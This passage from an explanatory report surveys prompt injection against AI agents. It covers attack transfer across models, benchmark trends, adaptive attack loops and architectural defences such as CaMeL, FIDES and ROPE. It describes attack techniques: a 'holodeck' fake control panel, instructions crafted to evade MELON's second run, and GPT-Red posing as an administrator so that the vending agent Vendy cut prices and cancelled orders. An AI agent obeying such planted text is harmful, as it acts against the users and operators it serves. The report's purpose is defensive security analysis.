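An attacker often doesn't know which model an agent runs on, so an attack is more valuable if it works on several. To see how common such attacks were, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against all 13 models that took part and two that didn't.

Attacks usually carried over from robust models to weak ones but rarely in the other direction. Of the 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% succeeded on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, succeeded on Opus 4.5, and only 1% succeeded on Sonnet 4.5. Someone who breaks the best-defended model therefore has a good chance of hijacking agents that run on other models too.

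The competition may exaggerate how well attacks carry over between models, because contestants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others. When OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders, by contrast, the attacks it found for one often failed on the rest.

In the most versatile attack in the competition, the agent was told that it was inside a simulation, which some versions called a "holodeck" after the virtual-reality room in *Star Trek*. The attack included a fake control panel, and models treated the instructions on it as though they came from someone in charge. One contestant submitted 63 slightly different versions, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models from several companies.

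Dziemian and colleagues conclude that models from different companies share weaknesses, probably because developers train all of them to follow instructions. Shared weaknesses let an attacker reuse a good attack on many targets with little extra work. But they also make the attack easier for developers to find and train against, so attackers gain most from a shared weakness before developers learn about it.

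### The trend on Gray Swan's benchmark in 2026

Gray Swan still runs competitions and turns the results into a benchmark for new models. The edition from the first half of 2026 has about 1,800 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models. The table shows how often attacks succeeded within 1, 10 and 15 attempts, averaged across scenarios. The figures come from the system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026. A dash means that the card gives the figure only in a chart.

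| Model | 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the restricted-access version of Fable 5, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. By September, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts was less than a sixth as high against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The rate against OpenAI's models fell by more than two-thirds from Sol to Astra.

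Other developers' models are easier to hijack. In Anthropic's comparison on the same benchmark, the most resistant model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. A user's risk therefore depends heavily on which model their agent runs on.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable than comparisons between one company's models, because the test conditions differed. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on, but tested the Claude models without the checks designed for prompt injection. The Claude results also include answers from older models that sometimes respond in place of the model being tested. These supplied 60% of the answers in Fable 5's test and 23% in Fable 5.1's.

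The improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 remains when we count only the answers each model produced itself. The attack success rate per attempt then falls from 1.43% to 0.07% (four successes in 5,471 attempts). The two sets of answers may cover different mixes of scenarios, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

Most of the remaining weakness is in agents that operate a computer through screenshots. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% of the time in coding and never in tool use. In the 2025 competition, tool use was the weakest area overall, although Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were weaker in computer use.

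The benchmark is static, so it can't measure how well a model would withstand an attacker who keeps revising attacks against it. Developers may also have trained their models on attacks similar to those in the benchmark. Gray Swan gave companies the 2025 attacks on their own models so that they could make later models more robust. If it does the same after each round, some of the improvement may come from such training.

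### Why scores from different editions don't form a trend

The table leaves out older scores because Gray Swan changes the benchmark as new attacks come in. Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts on an earlier edition and 4.8% on the one used here. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 20.0% to 27.0%. A chart that combined the editions would seem to show both models getting worse after release.

Comparing scores from different editions could also hide real progress. The attack success rate appears to have halved if we compare Opus 5's 2.0% on the earlier edition with Fable 5.1's 1.0% on the current one. When both models are scored on the current edition, the rate falls from 4.8% to 1.0%, a drop of almost four-fifths.

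Anthropic's testing changed in several ways at once. Anthropic reports only on models that contestants had not attacked in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. It therefore stopped reporting on some older models, which made nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks available. It also began testing with its hacking and biology classifiers switched on, which means an older model now answers some requests. OpenAI notes that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch.

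The new scenarios alone could explain the higher score for Opus 5. The earlier edition had 28 scenarios if Gray Swan removed none. Suppose that Opus 5 still averages 2.0% on those. To bring the overall average up to 4.8%, the nine new scenarios would have to average about 13.5%:

(37 × 4.8% − 28 × 2.0%) / 9 ≈ 13.5%

That is plausible, since hijacking succeeds much more often in some kinds of scenario than in others. In that case, the benchmark would have exposed weaknesses that Opus 5 always had, and attackers might not have improved at all. But the same rise could also come from better attacks in the old scenarios, or from hijackings of the older fallback model. We can't tell from the overall scores how much each change contributed.

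### Have attackers improved as well?

To measure attackers' progress, we need to keep the model and scenarios the same and change only the attacker. OpenAI came close to this when it ran GPT-Red on a copy of the 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. Human contestants had found successful attacks in 13% of the scenarios. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84%, even though it had not trained on them.

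That is a large improvement in less than a year. GPT-Red had the advantage of testing its attacks repeatedly and seeing detailed results, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that it would miss. But part of the improvement doesn't require a specialised attacker. GPT-5.5, which wasn't trained as an attacker, did about as well as the human contestants when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could try its attacks on the target first.

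GPT-Red's attacks also worked outside the laboratory. Andon Labs had set up an AI agent, Vendy, to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the real agent a message with false details identifying the sender as a trusted administrator. GPT-Red got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

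The evidence on human attackers is harder to interpret. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6, none succeeded. In Gray Swan's 2026 edition, attackers succeeded against Sol 27.0% of the time within 15 attempts. This suggests that people had since found attacks that the model's training didn't cover. However, some of the difference may come from the scenarios, because the 2025 set contained only attacks on agents that call tools, while the 2026 edition also covers coding and computer use.

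OpenAI's defences have so far improved faster than its own attacker, GPT-Red. GPT-Red's success rate per attempt fell with each release it was tried on, from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, reaching below 4%. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, so criminals can't use it, and OpenAI can train on its attacks before outsiders discover them. That lead will shrink if ordinary models become capable enough to find the same attacks, and developers without their own attacker may not have it.

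## What happens when attackers adapt to the defence?

A static benchmark replays old attacks, which the developer of a new defence can train on or filter out. Real attackers start work after the defence is in place, so they can design around it. A low attack success rate on a static benchmark may therefore mean that the defence is strong, or only that nobody has tried hard to break it.

The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, as an agent with no added defence. They used AgentDojo, a popular benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. The benchmark's standard attack never hijacked the agent, but an automated attacker that kept rewriting its text succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

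### How an adaptive test works

The tester chooses a task for the agent, a harmful goal for the attacker and a place for the planted text, such as the body of an email. Then a loop begins:

1. The attacker, usually another language model, proposes one or more texts.
2. The agent does its task with a text in place and the defence switched on, and the attacker observes the result.
3. A program or another model scores how close the agent came to the harmful goal.
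4. The attacker keeps the best texts, revises them and tries again.

The loop stops when an attack works or the budget runs out. The test in *AttriGuard* (2026) allows 200 runs per case and gives the attacker a description of the defence and a summary of its actions, including which tool calls it blocked.

*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". A "defense-adaptive" attack is designed around a particular defence, while an "iterative-adaptive" attack changes from one attempt to the next. Combining the two helps the attacker, as attacks on a defence called MELON illustrate. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON attributes it to the planted text. Nasr and colleagues got past MELON 76% of the time on one open model with an attacker that knew nothing about the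 defence. When given full details, the attacker wrote instructions that took effect only in the first run and succeeded 95% of the time.

Scoring an attacker's attempts is hard to get right. If the score records only success or failure, an attacker whose early attempts all fail learns nothing from them. In *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way to train models against injection, the attacker's score stayed at zero throughout for most combinations of model and defence, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. The researchers rightly did not count this as evidence of security, because a better attacker might not have got stuck.

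Nasr and colleagues reduced this problem by having another model grade each attempt from 1 to 10. But an attacker can learn to raise its grade without the attack working, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Twelve published defences

Early papers on prompt injection placed a fixed attack in a tool's output, as *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) recounts. Later papers rewrote the attack in response to the model. In April 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences this way in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* and got past all of them, with success rates consistently above 50%.

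That October, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences, tailoring their methods to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, and the group tested two others outside an agent, so eight of the results bear directly on hijacking.

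Seven of those eight are additions to an existing model. The table shows their results on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the automated search had up to 800 attempts per scenario.

| Defence | Static attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
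| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Spotlighting marks untrusted content so the model can tell it from real instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that content. Both assume that injections work by distracting the model from its task. Some of the successful attacks instead presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the task, so keeping the model's attention on the task didn't help.

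PromptGuard, Protect AI, Model Armor and PIGuard are classifiers that look for planted instructions. Many of the attacks that got past them read like routine office notices. A classifier can hardly block these without also blocking legitimate text. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it on.

The eighth defence was Meta's SecAlign-70B, the open model trained on pairs of good and bad answers. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks, and the search raised that to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks throughout training worked there, and OpenAI later used GPT-Red in the same way.

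The underlying model also made a difference. With the same seven additions, the search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini between 47% and 81% of the time. All of these models are from 2025, and the most resistant models of 2026 would probably do better. The study also left out defences that settle the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted content, since most of the chosen attacks could not have worked against them.

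### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them whether a defence was on. Contestants and the search both attacked the same 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

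The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could attack each scenario, while the search had only one run at it. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. So in 2025 automated search was already about as good as a committed individual, though not as good as hundreds of people together.

Most of the crowd's submissions failed. In the scenario used to test MELON, 11.1% of submissions hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended thinking when MELON was off, and 0.4% when it was on. MELON would be a serious obstacle to someone with one attempt, but the crowd still beat it. Other defences didn't even reduce the share of submissions that succeeded. In the Spotlighting scenario, 28.8% of submissions hijacked Gemini 2.5 Flash without the defence and 43.7% with it. Contestants of different skill may have tried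 the two versions, so Spotlighting may not have caused the rise.

An attacker can partly succeed with far less effort. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker that makes only a few calls to a language model. PIGuard blocked every static attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. Some of the ten defences gave real protection, especially those that constrain the system around the model. Progent, which also works outside the model, kept the success rate of adaptive attacks between 0.5% and 4.2% in its developers' own tests, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

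### How much do extra rounds help?

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how much attackers gain from repeated attempts. Three leading models attacked three others in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw each response and could change its approach for up to 15 rounds. The defender treated every round as a new conversation, so it couldn't use earlier attempts to recognise an attack. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0–1% in the first round to 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds.

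Some of that increase would occur even if the attacker learned nothing. If each round had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 rounds would succeed 14% of the time. With a 0.2% chance per round, that would fall to 3%. The figures show that repeated attempts raise the chance of success, but we would need a comparison with 15 unrelated attacks to know how much the learning added.

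The benchmark gives clearer evidence that attackers differ. Together, the three attacking models found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss more than half of what a mixed group would find.

Defenders differ too, in ways that an average doesn't show. Attackers had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. The defenders' rankings barely agreed across scenarios, scoring 0.21 on a scale where 1 means the same order every time. A company choosing a model for one job therefore can't rely much on overall success rates.

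### An adaptive attacker against coding agents

Gray Swan sells an adaptive attacker called Shade, which combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. Anthropic used Shade in the tests it published with Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the new models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks.

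The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models used extended thinking. The probes are the classifiers that check tool results for planted instructions.

| Model | Original Shade | Original, with probes | Stronger Shade | Stronger, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
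| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Fable seems to have barely improved when tested with the original Shade, despite its large improvement on Gray Swan's static benchmark. Sonnet 5, a less capable model, also appears to have been by far the hardest to hijack.

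Both impressions come mostly from Anthropic's other safeguards. Coding scenarios constantly trigger the hacking classifier, which passes the request to an older model, in this case Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5, so for those two models the test mainly measured Opus 4.8. It also answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, but none of those sent to Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded.

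The stronger Shade was a better test of Fable 5.1 because the model answered 2,826 requests itself, and again no attack on it succeeded. All the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and the attacker must have hijacked that model nearly nine times in ten to produce the overall success rate of 56.87%. Fable 5 and Opus 5, by contrast, were themselves vulnerable. It therefore seems likely that Fable 5.1 is more resistant to hijacking than Fable 5 and that the static benchmark showed the correct direction of change.

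Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable. It answered only the requests that the hacking classifier let through, and those may have contained the weaker attacks. Gray Swan also trained Shade on earlier models, so an attacker trained on Fable 5.1 might find something that works. A hijacking harms the user just as much when an older model is responsible, and an attacker might deliberately include text about hacking so that the older model handles the request. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

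Sonnet 5's results are the cleanest evidence on attackers' progress, since no older model answered in its place in the original test. On the same 40 scenarios, the better-trained attacker raised the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 from 0.3% to 19.47% and broke 36 scenarios, up from 7. The first result alone would have made Sonnet 5 look nearly safe. Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate without the probes, but Fable 5.1 had the lowest once they were on. The probes cut successful attacks on Sonnet 5 by only about a fifth, compared with four-fifths for Opus 5.

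### Computer use

Shade did much worse against agents that operate a computer through screenshots. Across 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, one of them through Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded 0.18% of the time against Opus 5, 2.25% against Sonnet 5 and 2.50% against Fable 5, so Sonnet 5 was among the weaker models in this setting. Without extended thinking, those rates rose to 3.57% for Opus 5 and 4.86% for Sonnet 5.

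In February, computer use was the weak point. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 with extended thinking succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%. In September, attackers given 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Opus 5 in one of 14 scenarios (7%). If the attacker and scenarios were similar, defences improved a lot in seven months.

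Results from coding agents are a reason for caution about that trend. In February, according to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. By September, the stronger Shade could hijack the newer Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios. The scenarios may have changed, but it seems unlikely that the newer model was so much worse. Anthropic describes the stronger attacker only for coding, so we don't know how training an attacker in a similar way would change the computer-use results.

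### Would a real attacker have the same advantages?

Anthropic treats the high coding figures as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to match them. Shade trained on the scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and every failed attempt raises the chance that someone notices.

The point about repeated attempts applies to some extent to the original Shade, which needed about 11 attempts on average to hijack the Fable 5.1 service. It matters less for the stronger Shade, because more than half of its attempts succeeded. A criminal with the same attacks would often need only one email.

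The remaining objection, that Shade trained on the same scenarios, is stronger. Shade could learn exactly what the user had asked for and which files the agent would open. A criminal writing to a stranger knows neither, and so has the harder task of writing a text that works whatever the user is doing. This objection applies most to a company that runs its own agent with private tools. It applies less to a consumer product, because an attacker can subscribe to the same service, fill a mailbox with invented messages and practise there. OpenAI's GPT-Red similarly practised on a simulated vending machine before attacking the real one.

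Training an attacker on some scenarios and testing it on others would show how much its success depends on knowing the scenario. GPT-Red succeeded in scenarios it had not trained on, which suggests that an automated attacker can do without that knowledge, at least against GPT-5.1. Shade's figures are best read as an upper estimate of the risk from an attacker new to the scenario, and as a reasonable indication of the risk from one who can practise on it beforehand.

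### What an adaptive attack costs

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the way encryption does if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day. That is the right standard for stopping a spy agency, but for ordinary crime the price of an attack matters. Although they did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break, their counts of attempts give some idea of that price.

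The median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13, for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, to 110, for GPT-5 Mini with MELON. These medians leave out the scenarios the search never broke, so they understate the effort. Some of the defences that failed still made attackers work harder. PIGuard raised the median on Gemini from 13 attempts to 46, and SecAlign-70B took 37, compared with 14 for the Llama model it was built from. Prompt sandwiching and Spotlighting each added only one attempt on Gemini.

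The effort an attack takes depends even more on the method. An older technique, which adjusts an attack one token at a time using the model's internal calculations, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to produce a 20-token text. According to *PIPETTE*, two current search methods need up to hundreds of trial runs per task, plus calls to the models that write and judge the attacks. The cost of human attackers is harder to estimate, but the competition drew hundreds of people with $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, or $500 per challenge.

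We can turn attempts into money with a rough example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Suppose that each practice run reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000:

50,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 + 2,000 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.48

At that price, 13 attempts cost about $6 and 110 cost about $53, excluding the cost of the model that writes the attacks. Hijacking a current model would probably take more attempts than hijacking a 2025 model did, but even 1,000 would cost $480. Training an attacker like Shade or GPT-Red costs far more, but its owner can use it on many targets.

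The attacker also pays for the design only once. If the $480 attack goes out to 10,000 agents and works on 1% of them, it hijacks 100 agents at a design cost of $4.80 each. The expense of adapting will deter criminals mainly when they have to design an attack for a single victim, or when a hijacked agent can't do anything worth paying for.

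## Can limits on what an agent may do stop hijacking?

Training and screening make attacks harder, but a patient attacker may still find text that hijacks the agent. Architectural defences are designed for that case. They use ordinary software outside the model to limit what a hijacked agent can do, so the persuasiveness of the attacker's text matters much less. Such limits can rule out some kinds of hijacking altogether, but the strict ones also stop agents from doing much of the work people want from them.

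### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together allow an agent to leak its user's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The email assistant that read the parcel notice had all three, since it could see the bank's messages, read mail from strangers and send mail. The theft would have failed if the assistant had lacked any one of them.

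The outgoing channel is easy to overlook. An agent without an email tool can still leak data if it can load images, because the stolen text can be part of an image's web address, which the site's owner can then read. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found similar leaks, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outgoing channel, but they can't do that when users themselves combine tools from several companies.

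Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's, since an agent can delete files or make a payment without any data leaving. Meta says that an agent with all three properties needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Its example, an email assistant called Email-Bot, could drop one of the three by reading mail only from trusted senders, working without any private data, or sending mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Each option removes something the user probably wanted.

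An agent can sometimes switch between configurations, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta notes that the rule addresses only the most serious consequences of injection, not lesser ones such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

An assistant that answers email needs all three properties, so researchers have looked for designs that allow them but prevent untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs for agents built on large language models (LLMs).

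| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted content | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a malicious document wrongly classified |
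| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt what the reading model passes on |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Corrupt the values the program works with |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

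Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern they propose restricts the tasks an agent can do.

Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. The planning model never receives the reading model's output. It refers to that output by a placeholder, and ordinary software inserts the real text when a tool needs it. Instructions in the text can't reach the planning model, but an attacker may have influenced the text that the tool receives.

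### One email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a check on those contents. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
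2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the text came from an untrusted source.
3. A model without tools reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter requires an answer in the form of an email address and marks it as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one that the user's policies already trust, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the user.

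Suppose the email contains a hidden paragraph telling the assistant to forward all messages from the bank. The reading model may treat this instruction as genuine, but it has no tools and the program contains no step that forwards anything, so the attack fails however the attacker words it.

A cleverer attacker writes that Bob has a new address and gives their own address instead of Bob's. Under the plain dual-LLM pattern, the reminder would go to the attacker. The harm would be greater if the user had asked to send Bob a confidential document. CaMeL's interpreter detects that an unfamiliar address came from an untrusted email and prompts the user before sending, so the attack succeeds only if the user approves.

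CaMeL can't stop the assistant from repeating a lie in information that the user asked it to pass on. Suppose the user wants the reminder to include the meeting's time, and an outsider has put the wrong time in the email. The program makes exactly the calls the user wanted and sends the reminder to the right person, but the reminder gives the wrong time. A stricter policy could refuse untrusted text in the body of a message, but then the assistant couldn't pass on anything it had read in an email.

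*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, reaches the same conclusion about a fixed plan. An injection can't add a tool call, but it can cause a wrong answer that the plan then uses. The paper also describes a subtler leak. Suppose a program sends one of two harmless replies, depending on the reading model's answer. Planted text can make that answer depend on a private fact, so anyone who sees which reply the program sent learns the fact. Neither reply contains private data, so a system that tracks only where data goes will miss the leak.

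### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner work step by step, as an ordinary agent does. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for whether the agent can trust it and one for who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

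Software checks these labels before each tool call. One policy allows an agent to take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient has permission to read it. FIDES can apply either policy or both, depending on the tool.

FIDES hides untrusted results from the planner in placeholders. The planner may open one, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and it can no longer use many tools. If the planner needs only a little information, a model without tools can read the untrusted text instead. For example, if a user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in their latest emails, that model can read the emails and answer yes or no. An attacker can still cause a false "yes", but a one-word answer can't contain instructions to send money.

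### The price in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four areas. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none once software enforced the policies. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed without an attack.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
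| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Security cut the average completion rate across the four areas from 84% to 50%. The rate fell most in banking and messaging, partly because over 40% of their tasks require the agent to read something before it can determine what to do. Some of the drop occurred because the model handled placeholders poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. This part of the drop should shrink as models improve.

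CaMeL has done worse in other researchers' tests. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on it succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw itself, which keeps the normal agent loop and lets a few attacks through, completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies on, about half as many as a similar agent. With its policies off, CaMeL did about as well as that agent, so on these tasks the policies reduced completion more than planning in advance did. Developers who built another system with similar policies concluded that many AgentDojo tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

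A defence can also reduce successful attacks to zero by taking tools away. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a filter that removes any tool the task doesn't seem to need stopped every attack on a set of banking tasks, but the agent's completion rate fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. Only 4.3% of those attacks worked without any defence, so the filter prevented few hijackings for such a large drop in completed tasks.

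Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to the secure agents. The test counts a failure when a policy stops FIDES, although in practice the agent could ask its user for approval. The undefended agent acts as if its user had approved everything in advance. If the comparison instead counts how often each agent must ask, simple labels reduce the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Prudentia, an agent that knows the policies and plans around them, reduces it by a factor of up to 1.9.

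This is a good argument for any product that would otherwise ask about every action. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user approves the email once instead of approving each action. But if an attacker has hidden an eleventh item in the email, vouching for the email gives that item the same trust as the rest.

### Did these defences face adaptive attackers?

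The zero for FIDES came from a fixed attack, and SecureClaw's comparison with CaMeL used AgentDojo's standard set of cases. Such results normally deserve little confidence, because other defences that looked nearly perfect in static tests later failed. These deserve more because the interpreter that blocks a call never processes the attacker's text, so more persuasive wording can't change its decision.

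A tester can go further and leave out the attacker's text. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes limits on what one agent may delegate to another. Its tests insert the malicious tool call directly, as though the model were already hijacked, and check whether the limits stop it. This is a harder test of the limits than any injection. The limits also reduced task completion in interactive use by a modest 8.6 percentage points.

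An adaptive attacker would look for mistakes in the policies. *The Same Zero* describes one in its own defence, which checked fields with names like "recipient" and "to". The fields in AgentDojo's email tool are named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the defence didn't check them. The three attacks that did succeed all changed the user's password.

A developer can close such gaps by checking every field of every tool, though each new tool needs the same check.

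### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

Fixed plans work well on AgentDojo partly because its tasks are predictable. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to revise its plan as it goes. Costa and colleagues use a looser test, counting tasks where the right actions or answer depend on what the agent finds, and their percentages imply about 20 such tasks. By either count, an agent can look secure on most tasks by sticking to its first plan.

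Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan and follow some instructions from outsiders, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Defences that rely on an initial plan became much less useful, and classifiers that look for planted instructions blocked so many helpful instructions that agents completed almost no tasks.

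Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, found that CaMeL completed none of these tasks. Their own defence restricts where sensitive values may come from, instead of fixing the agent's plan in advance. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and other trusted information, and decides which sources are allowed for each sensitive field. A payment's recipient, for instance, might have to appear in the request, in a message from a verified sender whom the user named, or in the user's own records. The agent can then read anything and choose its actions freely, but software blocks a sensitive call if the value isn't in an allowed source.

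If a user asks the agent to summarise a document that Lily shared and send the summary back to her, ROPE accepts the address on Lily's authenticated email. It would reject an address from a stranger's message that claimed to be from Lily. A GPT-4o mini agent with ROPE completed 36.7% of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent. With ROPE, 0.3% of attacks succeeded.

Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE against staged attacks, which spread the malicious goal over several steps. These attacks succeeded 28.7% to 71.0% of the time against three undefended models and never against ROPE. MELON, the defence that runs the agent a second time, kept their success rate to 0.4% or less. But agents using it completed only 13.9% to 26.8% of their tasks under attack, compared with 40.9% to 47.2% for agents using ROPE.

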